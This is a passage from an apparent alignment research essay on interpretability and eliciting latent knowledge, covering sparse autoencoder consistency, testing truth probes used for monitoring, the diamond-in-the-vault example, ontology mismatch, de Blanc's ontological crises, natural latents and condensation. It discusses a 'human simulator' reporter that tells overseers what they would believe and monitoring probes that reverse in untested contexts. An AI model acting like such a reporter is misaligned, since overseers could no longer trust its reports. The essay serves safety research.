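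The other method trains a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Leask and colleagues used 2,304 new features to describe the 49,152 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with about four new features for each original one. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. To test these breakdowns, they gave a language model descriptions of one feature's parts and asked it to pick that feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

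This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are combinations. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the "Einstein" feature may include something that is missing from its parts. The study also covered only two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries.

Later work found further problems with treating a dictionary as the model's own list of concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same autoencoder twice on the same data can produce different concepts, and calls agreement between runs a "bare minimum" for uses such as oversight. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studied networks that solve physics equations, the best-matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Results may be more consistent for language models, but the same mathematical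 problem applies, since many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, still consider one feature per concept a worthwhile goal, and examined hundreds of dictionaries to see how close they came to it. The features that contributed most to the activations were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. An average over all features can hide this because it gives rare features the same weight as common ones.

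A model could still have a single ontology that sparse autoencoders fail to recover, though Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. A feature for "blue square" is poor evidence that the model constructed that category, because the autoencoder may have combined "blue" and "square" to reduce its sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task, which in effect means studying the model with a task-specific ontology.

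### Checking a probe before relying on it

Anyone using a probe for monitoring should test it in contexts unlike those it was fitted on, with questions about the topic of each conversation. Testing only on general facts can give false reassurance. After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered 95% of general questions correctly and none of the questions about chakras. *Social Priors* (2026) also found that a truth direction fitted to Qwen3 32B still separated ordinary true and false statements very well in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, but this doesn't show how well the direction would work on a topic that a conversation had distorted.

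Most of the work in such tests is writing and labelling new questions for each context, which is why Lampinen and colleagues covered only a few conversations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a check that takes less work. It fits a second classifier to the wording alone and measures how much of the probe's success that classifier can match. Testers should also compare layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe that was almost perfect on simple statements got negated ones backwards in several early layers but handled them well in the middle layers. Even thorough testing can't rule out failure in an untested context.

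Fitting the probe across many contexts should help, as averaging over the two turns did in the invented example, but it requires more labelled data and may leave a weaker signal. It also offers limited protection, since the direction that Lampinen and colleagues fitted to stay accurate during opposite day still reversed during the chakra conversation. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) instead fits a separate probe for each pattern of reasoning, but a monitor would have to choose the right one. With either approach, the probe could still track what the model will assert rather than what is true, if the two matched in every context used for fitting. Research on eliciting latent knowledge addresses this problem directly.

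The third check is to steer along the direction at several points in a conversation and see whether the effect stays the same. This requires access to the model's activations and many extra runs, which take more computing as the conversation grows. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, used about 500 GPU hours to compare truth directions with and without context in four models of 3 to 12 billion weights. They also reported that steering along these directions reliably changed the models' answers. Such a result shows that a direction can affect the output, but the model may not normally rely on it, and the effect may come from something other than truth. Consistent results at several points make a reversal less likely at the points in between, but they are weak evidence about a different conversation.

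## Eliciting latent knowledge when the ontology changes with the task

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of finding out what an AI system represents as true, including things that people can't check and that the system may not say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem with the example of a vault that holds a diamond.

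### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards the diamond by operating the vault's locks and other machinery. Its predictor is a network that takes the camera's recording so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief put a screen in front of the camera and take the diamond while the predicted video still looks fine.

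To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the screen somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter on cases they fully understand and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

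To make the problem precise, they suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The people's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

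- A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's. It finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- A human simulator looks only at the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
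|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief clumsily puts up a screen and takes the diamond | A picture that is obviously fake | No | No |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases, and both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only on the last case, which people would label wrongly. Training on more cases like the first three can't help, and a single wrong label favours the simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake.

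Christiano and colleagues also consider improving the labels by having someone operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result with inside knowledge. But a simulator that uses the same human concepts and reasons more thoroughly than the observers could still match those labels. AI assistants could also teach people new science, but the predictor might learn some things with far less computation than it would take to explain them.

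### Ontology mismatch

A more drastic step would be to have people label cases using the best Bayes net that any training process can find. Christiano and colleagues object that this net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", a problem they call an ontology mismatch. For example, an AI might model atoms where people think in terms of solid objects, or it might forecast social trends without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and may have no short explanation. Even when the predictor is a tidy probabilistic model, it can be difficult to find how it corresponds to the human model, and they call this part of the problem "ontology identification".

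Penalizing complicated reporters during training can favour the simulator over the translator. The translator needs only a dictionary, but that dictionary can become more complex than the model of human reasoning that the simulator has to contain. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. To translate the name of an object, the reporter needs its exact pattern of cells, so the dictionary grows with the size of the patterns. The rules that people use to predict the objects grow more slowly, so for large enough patterns the simulator is simpler.

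Christiano and his colleagues thought limiting the reporter's computation was more promising. The simulator has to run inference over the people's whole net to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This advantage disappears if the predictor is enormous and the human reasoning is fairly easy. They found no method that worked in every case they could imagine, but Christiano still put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%.

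Experiments since then have mostly tested whether a model will reveal something that people could easily understand. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes training a language model to keep a secret word, then recovering the word with methods that examine the model's internals. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes testing such methods on models that already withhold information. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, whereas earlier methods trained a separate decoder to read the activations. These are useful tests of honesty, but recovering a secret word requires no translation between ontologies because the word is already part of our language.

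### From one map to a family of maps

A direct translator is a single map. If S is the set of states in the predictor's ontology and H is the set of states in ours, the reporter is a function

r: S → H

For example, r takes "carbon crystal at these coordinates" to "diamond in the vault". On the construction view, though, there is no single S. A system that builds an ontology S_t for each task t needs a separate function for each one:

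r_t: S_t → H

Nobody can write these functions in advance if the ontologies don't exist until the tasks arrive. The alternative is one general reporter R that takes both an ontology and a state in it, so that R(S_t, s) = r_t(s). Such a reporter would have to model the process that generates the ontologies, or at least interpret any ontology it produces.

For some tasks no translation exists. Suppose the vault's owner asks the system to cut the heating bill, and it builds a model with variables for temperature, open doors and the number of people inside. This model represents the vault the same way whether or not the diamond is there. A map r_t can answer a question only if any two situations that S_t represents identically have the same answer, and here that condition fails. A reporter attached to this model could only guess about the diamond. This differs from the original problem, in which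 the knowledge is present but the reporter fails to pass it on.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues come close to the idea of a family of maps. They suggest that a predictor might identify the kinds of object in a scene and then train a special-purpose model to simulate them faster. The reporter would then need to learn an "inner" reporter for each input. They fear that it would instead learn an inner human simulator, which would score just as well in training. As possible remedies, they suggest finding the inner model and showing it to the people who supply the labels, or having the AI give evidence that its answer is good. They were unsure whether solving the basic problem would make this case easy or whether this case contained most of the difficulty.

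They don't discuss how many labels a family of maps would require. Suppose a system makes 20 yes-or-no choices whenever it builds a model, such as whether to treat the diamond as one object, whether to track the weight on the pedestal and whether to group doors by room or by electrical circuit. It can then build 2²⁰ (1,048,576) different ontologies. If people label a thousand cases, each in a different ontology, more than 99.9% of the ontologies have no label.

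That comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a learner rarely needs an example of everything. An image classifier has seen almost none of the pictures that could exist. What matters is how the translation depends on the 20 choices:

| How the translation depends on the choices | Pieces of translation to learn | Labels that bear on each piece, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each choice has its own effect | 40 | About 500 |
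| Choices interact in pairs | 760 | About 250 |
| All 20 interact | 1,048,576 | Usually none |

A thousand labels are plenty if each choice has its own effect, so the number of ontologies alone doesn't make elicitation hopeless. But if a variable's meaning depends on all the choices together, almost nothing the reporter learns in one ontology applies to another.

However, changing ontologies favour the human simulator. It needs only the actions and the predicted video, and every version of the predictor produces a video, so one simulator works for all 1,048,576 ontologies. The translator has to work for each of them too, but it must interpret each ontology to do so, so a complexity penalty would push training towards the simulator even more strongly than it does with a fixed ontology.

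In their original proposals, Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors, because a true translator should depend on the details of one predictor while a simulator should work with almost any. This penalty also becomes much less appealing if the ontology changes with the task, because it would count against the kind of translator people want, one that works with many ontologies. The penalty might still make sense if applied to the process that generates the ontologies, but researchers would then have to define what counts as a different process.

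### Labels that come out true under the wrong reading

A further objection comes from logic. We can treat the labels as sentences, such as "the diamond is in the vault in video 7", and the reporter as an interpretation that assigns each word to something inside the predictor. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language for describing objects and their properties, has an interpretation that makes every sentence true. The objects in that interpretation can be anything, as long as there are enough of them, and a network with billions of internal numbers has a great many.

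Suppose people label ten videos and say that the diamond is present in six. A reporter could define "diamond present" as "the activations match one of these six recordings". This definition fits all ten labels, but it has nothing to do with diamonds and is useless for an eleventh video. A less crude reporter could attach the word "diamond" to the predictor's variable for the spotlight, if the spotlight was on in exactly those six videos. It would then accurately report the predictor's state for the spotlight instead of the diamond.

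Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found much the same problem in a common interpretability method, which tests whether a neural network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers learn a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, swap in values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map with no limit on its complexity can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

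The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In each test sentence, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task matched the untrained models almost perfectly. With linear maps, the quality of the match followed the model's real ability more closely.

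But the flexible map failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether a map generalizes to new cases. This check answers the logician's objection well when the ontology is fixed, because a lookup table or a chance connection with the spotlight will usually fail on new videos.

Labels are a much weaker check on a reporter that can interpret its terms differently for each task. Suppose the word "diamond" has 1,000 possible readings, and each of the 999 wrong ones has an independent 50% chance of agreeing with any given label. If the reporter must use one reading for all tasks, the expected number of wrong readings that fit 20 labels is 999/2²⁰, or about 0.001. If the 20 labels are spread across 20 tasks and the reporter can use a new reading for each, about 500 wrong readings fit each task's label, so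 the reporter can match all 20 labels while using a different meaning of "diamond" each time.

More labels per task would remove these accidental readings but not the human simulator, which agrees with the labels by design. Requiring one general rule for choosing the readings would restore some of the lost evidence, since people could fit the rule on some tasks and test it on others, but a general human simulator would also pass that test.

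### Extending the answers automatically

Some alignment researchers have asked what would follow if a procedure could find the right correspondence automatically from a limited set of easy cases. Suppose the procedure is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. People could then add the new cases to the easy set and run the procedure again. If it could always find another case, repeating it might eventually settle every question.

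That seems too optimistic. If someone grinds the diamond to dust and leaves it on the pedestal, a jeweller would say the diamond is gone, while a chemist who wanted the carbon might say it is still there. The right answer depends on why someone is asking, and the easy cases contain no information about that. The procedure would need information about our purposes, or at least a way to detect where to stop.

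This is a reason for doubt, but far from a proof of impossibility. Perfect safety is a demanding standard, especially over many rounds. If each round has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is only 37%. The procedure could also answer "unclear" about the dust and still be useful, because a planner could choose plans that leave the diamond plainly intact. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers for a similar reason.

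When the ontology changes with the task, a procedure that works perfectly for one ontology may fail for the next. It would need new labels for each task, unless the new task shared a situation with an earlier one. Suppose the system's models for guarding the vault and for cleaning it both describe last Tuesday night. If the procedure has established from the guarding model that the diamond was there that night, that answer can serve as a label for the cleaning model. Answers from the cleaning model might then serve as labels for a third task. Translation could spread this way between tasks with overlapping situations, but mistakes would spread too. The spread would stop at a task with no such overlap, or one whose model leaves out the diamond.

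### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

A change of ontology creates the same difficulty for an AI system's goals as for its answers. An agent may have a goal defined in one ontology and then adopt another in which that goal makes no sense. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If its programmers replace its classical model of physics with a quantum one, the new ontology may contain no atoms in the old sense, so it is no longer obvious what the agent should do.

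If U is a utility function, which gives each state in the old ontology O₀ a value, and φ is a map from the new ontology O₁ to the old one, then the agent can value new states by translating them first:

U₁(s) = U(φ(s))

If the map is uncertain, the agent averages over the old states that a new state might correspond to. To find a good φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back and get roughly what it would have predicted in the new ontology. The same should hold starting from the old ontology. The agent's predictions about what it will see should also agree across the two ontologies.

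He tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four locations and then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. A computer search produced the map in this table. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing at the third of the old locations.

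| New location | Corresponding old location | Value when the goal is the right end | Value when the goal is old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives unchanged, because the agent can tell in both ontologies when it is at the right end. The other goal becomes less clear. The agent still prefers location 4, but it now gives half value to the middle of the corridor, which was not part of that goal.

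The loss grows if the agent keeps translating its own translations. De Blanc's numbers imply that the value of old location 3 falls from 1 to about 0.86 after one translation to the new ontology and back, and to about 0.48 after ten, when location 2 is worth nearly as much. An agent that translated its goal from one temporary ontology to the next could therefore lose it gradually, without making a large mistake at any step. Keeping the original statement of the goal and translating that afresh for every task would be much safer.

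De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. Christiano and colleagues think it has the same weakness as their own proposals, because a map can satisfy this kind of test without being the intended one. His method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The corridor example relies heavily on this assumption, because the view from each end links the two ontologies.

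### Where to keep a goal

If an agent's ontology lasts only as long as a task, its goal has to be defined in terms of something else. The simplest choice is its observations, since the camera produces the same kind of picture whatever model the agent is using. De Blanc rejects this option because people care about the world, not the signal. In the vault example, the system would be rewarded for a picture of a diamond, so showing the camera a perfect image of the diamond on a screen would earn as much reward as keeping the diamond perfectly secure.

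The agent could instead keep one permanent ontology for its goals and use temporary ones for everything else. For each task t, it would use a map φ_t from the temporary ontology to the permanent one and assign each state s the utility U(φ_t(s)). This avoids the gradual loss from repeated translation, but it brings back the need for a separate map for each task. It also partly returns to the single-model view, since the agent would keep a lasting set of categories for the things it is supposed to care about.

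A third option is to use the goal as a rule for building ontologies, so that the system could not treat two situations as the same if they differ in value under the goal. A mover who wants to protect an antique chair couldn't then just count the chairs in the van. This would work like adding a value function in Grimm and colleagues' account, and it might require fairly few extra resources if the model is factored. But the system has to recognize which situations differ in value before it builds the model, so it still needs an earlier description in which the goal makes sense.

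Finally, Christiano and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which an AI keeps people safe, preserves their options and leaves the difficult choices to their wiser future selves. The AI would need to answer only fairly ordinary questions, such as whether a person is alive and whether a camera shows what is really there. Far fewer concepts would then need translating, but those few must still be expressible in every ontology the system uses to make an important decision.

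### What different tasks may have in common

The case for a family of maps is weaker if the ontologies have a common source. Wong and colleagues suppose that people build each small, temporary model from a lasting body of knowledge, and an AI system may do the same. A reporter could then ignore the temporary models and read the lasting knowledge, which would let it answer questions about the diamond even while the system was working on the heating bill. But it would miss conclusions the system reaches only inside a temporary model, for example that a cold night will jam the vault's lock. The lasting knowledge also may not have a single ontology.

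The temporary models may also share parts. The agents that play ARC-AGI-3 build a new program for each game, largely from familiar ideas such as pushing and matching. If an AI's ontologies are new arrangements of old features, a reporter can learn to translate the features and then work out the arrangement. This case corresponds to the favourable rows of the table of 20 choices and seems more likely for current systems. New features would be harder to translate, and so would old features whose meaning depends on the arrangement.

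Shared observations link one ontology to another, as the ends of the corridor did, but they help less than they seem to because the human simulator can work from them alone. A reporter that relies only on them can be consistently wrong about the perfect screen.

Comparing answers across tasks is more promising. If 100 tasks involve the same situation, there are 4,950 pairs of answers about the diamond to compare. The most useful pairs come from tasks with different observations. Suppose one model predicts the camera's picture and another predicts the reading of a scale under the pedestal. If a thief takes the diamond and uses a screen to hide the theft from the camera, the scale's reading still changes. A human simulator would then say that the diamond is there for the first model and gone for the second. A direct translator would say that it is gone for both, provided that each model represented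 the theft. Having many ontologies could therefore help by providing more chances to catch a bad reporter.

Christiano and colleagues consider a similar check, in which people compare a reporter's answers across many inputs to one predictor. They suspect that a bad reporter could always find a way to look consistent, for instance by working out what people would believe if they saw all the evidence together. But they consider this argument far from conclusive, because keeping false answers consistent across enough situations might take more computation than telling the truth. The same could be true across tasks. In practice, they would also train several different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

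A system may be easier to interpret if it writes its model down. If the vault system wrote a program for each task, people could see that the heating model had no variable for the diamond, and would know not to use that model to answer questions about the diamond. They could also give the program to the reporter, which would then have a description of the ontology as well as a state in it. This makes translation easier but not safe, because the names in the program can mislead and the system may not act on what it has written.

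All of these replies except the comparison of answers depend on something staying the same across tasks, whether a store of knowledge, a set of features or a way of writing models. If that common part includes the concepts people care about, one small dictionary might work for a very large number of ontologies. The theory of natural latents is meant to establish when different models must share such concepts.

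## Whether shared concepts survive a change of task: natural latents

Some alignment researchers expect a wide range of minds to end up with largely the same concepts, because some summaries of the world are much more useful than others. John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference far away. A driver deciding whether to overtake a lorry needs to know its length and speed, but not how the boxes inside are arranged. Wentworth proposes that small summaries like this are usually enough to predict effects far away, and that most human concepts are such summaries. If the hypothesis is right, a system that builds a new ontology for every task might still use something close to our concepts each time.

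Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer some everyday evidence that different minds form similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could mean. Neural networks contain features that people recognize, and engineers can merge separately trained networks with some success. But those networks learned mostly from text and pictures that people made, so they may be converging on a human view of the world. The paper's main contribution is a mathematical result that gives two conditions under which one mind's concept must have a translation in another's.

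### Two conditions and two batches of coin flips

Suppose the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets both conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either part alone, so we can still recover it if the other part is missing.

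Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else.

For example, suppose someone flips a bent coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is its chance p of landing heads. Given the bias, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because either batch alone gives a close estimate of the bias. The share of heads in a batch has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1000), which is at most about 0.016. If the bias is 0.6, one batch might suggest 0.61 and the other 0.59.

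Other summaries of the flips fail one of the conditions. The exact order of heads and tails in the first batch fails redundancy, because it can't be worked out from the second batch. A summary that records only whether most flips were heads fails mediation. A majority of heads could come from a bias of 0.55 or 0.95, so the details of the first batch would still help to predict the second.

Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors in bits, where the result of one fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, two batches have different majorities only about 1.8% of the time, nearly always because the bias is close to one half. Someone who has seen one batch still has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other.

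### The translation theorem

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may use completely different latent variables. It makes three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob divide the data into the same two parts.
2. They give the same probabilities for what those parts will contain. They may disagree about everything else.
3. Each agent's latents meet the mediation condition.

Alice can then be sure that Bob's latents determine hers, whatever latents he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

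The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ with some function f₁ or from X₂ with some function f₂, and the two answers always agree. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's latents are fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, since otherwise they would sometimes differ. Fixing Bob's latents therefore fixes Alice's latent.

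Alice's latent must meet the redundancy condition to guarantee that Bob's latent determines it. Suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more from it about X₂. Bob's latent then determines Alice's only if X₁ does. The same argument applies to X₂, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's latent on their own.

If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, so translation works in both directions. If it isn't, Bob may be tracking extra details that Alice can't recover.

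The theorem also tolerates small errors. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, Bob's latents leave at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. For the majority of the coin flips, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

The coin's exact bias is a harder case, because no batch fully determines it. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that whenever a latent meets the conditions in this looser, statistical sense, there is another latent that each part almost determines. They withdrew their first proof in an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, but a new proof followed about a year later.

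For eliciting latent knowledge, a small average error may not be enough. Suppose a thief puts a perfect screen in front of the camera once in 10,000 cases, and the diamond is safe in all the others. The camera leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. The theorem would allow an error of twice that, so a translation could miss every theft and stay within the limit.

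Also, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and the function that connects them could be very hard to compute.

### Dividing the same data differently

A change of task can affect which parts of the data an agent compares. Suppose someone photographs a kitchen and a bedroom on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each photograph shows whether the room's walls are light or dark and whether the day is sunny or cloudy. The kitchen's wall colour is unrelated to the bedroom's, and Monday's weather is unrelated to Tuesday's.

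| How to divide the four photographs | Natural latent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| By day | The colours of the two rooms | The weather |
| By room | The weather on the two days | The colours |

A decorator, who cares about what stays the same from day to day, would divide the photographs by day. Someone checking a weather forecast would divide them by room. Both conditions hold exactly for each division, but we can't infer anything about the weather from the colours. The theorem's first assumption therefore fails, so we can't use it to translate one concept into the other.

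Neither concept is arbitrary, though. A system that kept all four photographs could work out whichever concept it needed. This fits the selection view, although there are 524,287 ways to divide just 20 observations into two groups.

How the observations are divided into parts matters even when everyone agrees on the latent. If each flip of the bent coin is a separate part, no single part reveals the bias. Any 999 of the 1,000 flips together still reveal it, but Wentworth and Lorell's limit on the error gets looser as the number of parts grows. They recommend grouping observations into larger parts, which requires some idea of which observations belong together.

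Agreement on predictions can also fail. A commenter on Ruthenis's research agenda, described below, pointed out that we want "water" to be the same concept before and after people learn that it is H₂O, even though the discovery changes their predictions. The theorem might still connect the two concepts through predictions that stay the same, such as the temperature at which water freezes. It helps less with the vault system's heating model, which makes no predictions about the diamond.

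### The burning house

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the general properties of dogs as an example of a natural latent across individual dogs. Someone who has studied one group of dogs knows roughly what to expect of another, and the details of any particular dog add little.

Barsalou's category of things to take from a burning house is useful, but not because of a natural latent over the objects' own properties. If we put the child and the dog in one group and the stereo and the blanket in another, we can learn almost nothing about the second group from the first, except that its members are worth saving.

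We can find a better candidate by looking at people's choices. What a family carried out of the bedroom suggests how much time they had and what they value, and so does what they carried out of the living room. The time they had and their values may therefore be close to a natural latent over the two sets of choices. This fits Barsalou's finding that people named such categories much more consistently when they knew the goal from a story.

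The concepts that make up the category may also be easier to translate than the category itself. A suitcase's weight affects how it feels to lift and how far it bends a shelf, so we can estimate the weight from either. An outsider who shares the concept of weight and knows what the family values could work out most of what "take this first" means, even without a word for it.

### A standalone world model

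Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, hopes to use natural abstractions to build a standalone world model, one that isn't part of an agent with goals. People could then search it for knowledge such as how to align a more powerful AI system. Ruthenis compares this to understanding a vast program while learning new physics from a textbook.

The plan is to produce the model by compressing a large, varied body of data. The shortest complete description would contain no repetition, so whatever many details share should end up in a higher-level variable, much like a natural latent. To keep the result readable, the process would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. Before using a better language, it would have to define that language in Python. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of small, understandable steps. This expectation seems plausible only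 if the world has the layered structure that the natural abstraction hypothesis describes.

Natural latents are not enough for this, because their definition starts from a fixed list of variables. Ruthenis explains the problem in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2: Shifting Structures*, using a glider in Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further down and to the right.

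| Step | Live cells (column, row) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2,1), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3) |
| 4 | (3,2), (4,3), (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) |
| 8 | (4,3), (5,4), (3,5), (4,5), (5,5) |

Only one of the glider's original cells is still live after four steps, and none after eight. The glider is clearly still the same object, but no fixed set of cells makes it up. We could compare the block of cells it occupies now with the block it will occupy later, but we would already have to know where the glider is to choose those blocks.

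The same difficulty arises in ordinary perception. The light-sensitive cells in a person's eye respond to a dog at one moment and a lamp post at the next, and the front page of a newspaper describes different events each day. In both cases the structure changes from sample to sample, whereas most methods for learning a structure assume many samples from one fixed structure.

Ruthenis proposes that the system try different ways of transforming the data until a familiar pattern appears, starting with those most likely to work given the objects it has already found. People seem to do something similar with a confusing painting, when they wonder whether a shape is a face or an arm until the picture makes sense. But the system can learn what a glider is only from examples, and it can't recognize the examples until it knows what a glider is. Ruthenis offers only preliminary ideas about how to solve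 this problem.

A commenter suggested adding variables that control how other variables are related. One variable could give the glider's position, which determines which cells to look at, and another could describe the pattern in those cells. On a board of 100 by 100 cells, one pattern and two coordinates would replace almost 10,000 descriptions, each of a glider in a fixed place. Further variables could control these relationships in turn. Ruthenis had already tried "switch-variables" that select which part of the world to look at, and found them clunky. The commenter planned to measure how well different networks of dependencies fit the data as the controlling variable changes, but had not yet done so.

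Another commenter doubted that a system needs to search explicitly, except when something goes wrong. A program could watch a single glider for 1,000 steps and collect every cell that changed to find the glider's trail, then narrow it down in similar ways. This seems a good way to find a first example, though it would probably be harder on a crowded board where trails cross.

The glider complicates the dispute about fixed and temporary ontologies, because the concept stays the same while the cells that make up the glider change. A reporter that had learned which activations represented an object at one moment might read the wrong activations at the next, even if the system's ontology had not changed.

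### Objections to the agenda

One critic argued that a good world model needs an agent, because there is no end to what one could learn about anything, and only wants and concerns can determine what is worth learning. For example, someone who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could study whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the training data, and that human world models are "lazy", meaning that they store knowledge in separate pieces and put together a concept such as "a triangular lightbulb" only when it is needed. Ruthenis argued that a human operator could do the same with a standalone model. This answers the worry about endless combinations, but the operator would still have to know which concepts to combine.

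Others objected that the plan requires a revolution in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data. Ruthenis hopes to avoid the field's usual obstacles by using different theory. One critic replied that researchers in the field had studied layered, reusable concepts for decades, and asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis moved the discussion to private messages, so the public exchange gives little reason to expect rapid progress.

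Another critic cited Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis accepted this but denied that a complex model has to be unreadable. Wikipedia is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet readers can find what they want in it. This reply seems right that the theorem doesn't rule out a well-organized model, but it doesn't show how to get one.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a rival account of when minds share concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk where a clerk looks up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organize the notebooks so the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

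The four photographs show how this differs from a natural latent. Nothing in the example appears in every photograph, so there is no natural latent over all four as separate parts. With each photograph as a question, the best arrangement has four notebooks of 1 bit each:

| Notebook | Tagged with |
|---|---|
| Kitchen's colour | Both photographs of the kitchen |
| Bedroom's colour | Both photographs of the bedroom |
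| Monday's weather | Both photographs from Monday |
| Tuesday's weather | Both photographs from Tuesday |

A clerk can describe any one photograph with 2 bits and all four together with 4 bits. Describing the four separately would take 8 bits, because every colour and every day's weather would appear twice. Condensation therefore recovers both the decorator's concepts and the forecaster's without choosing between their ways of dividing the data.

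Eisenstat proved that two sets of notebooks that are close enough to optimal must contain approximately the same concepts. But the agents still have to start from the same questions. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, notes that both theories assume agreement on a few initial variables and derive agreement on the rest. For example, if the only question is whether the two rooms are the same colour, the best notebook contains a single bit, "same" or "different", and nobody could work out either room's colour from it.

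A mix of questions is also essential. If each visitor asked only one question, the clerk could keep a complete answer to each in its own notebook and lose nothing by repeating information. The case for a shared world model also depends on there being several related tasks. But condensation considers only the effort of fetching information, not the effort of reasoning with it. Amarel's macro-moves were useful mainly because they reduced the amount of reasoning needed.

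The concepts in different models may also not match one to one. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers a random walk, such as a counter that moves one step left or right each second. One model might record the counter's position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at different times. Their variables would differ, but a few variables from one model are enough to estimate any variable in the other fairly well. Translating between the models would be like using a short phrase for a word with no one-word equivalent.

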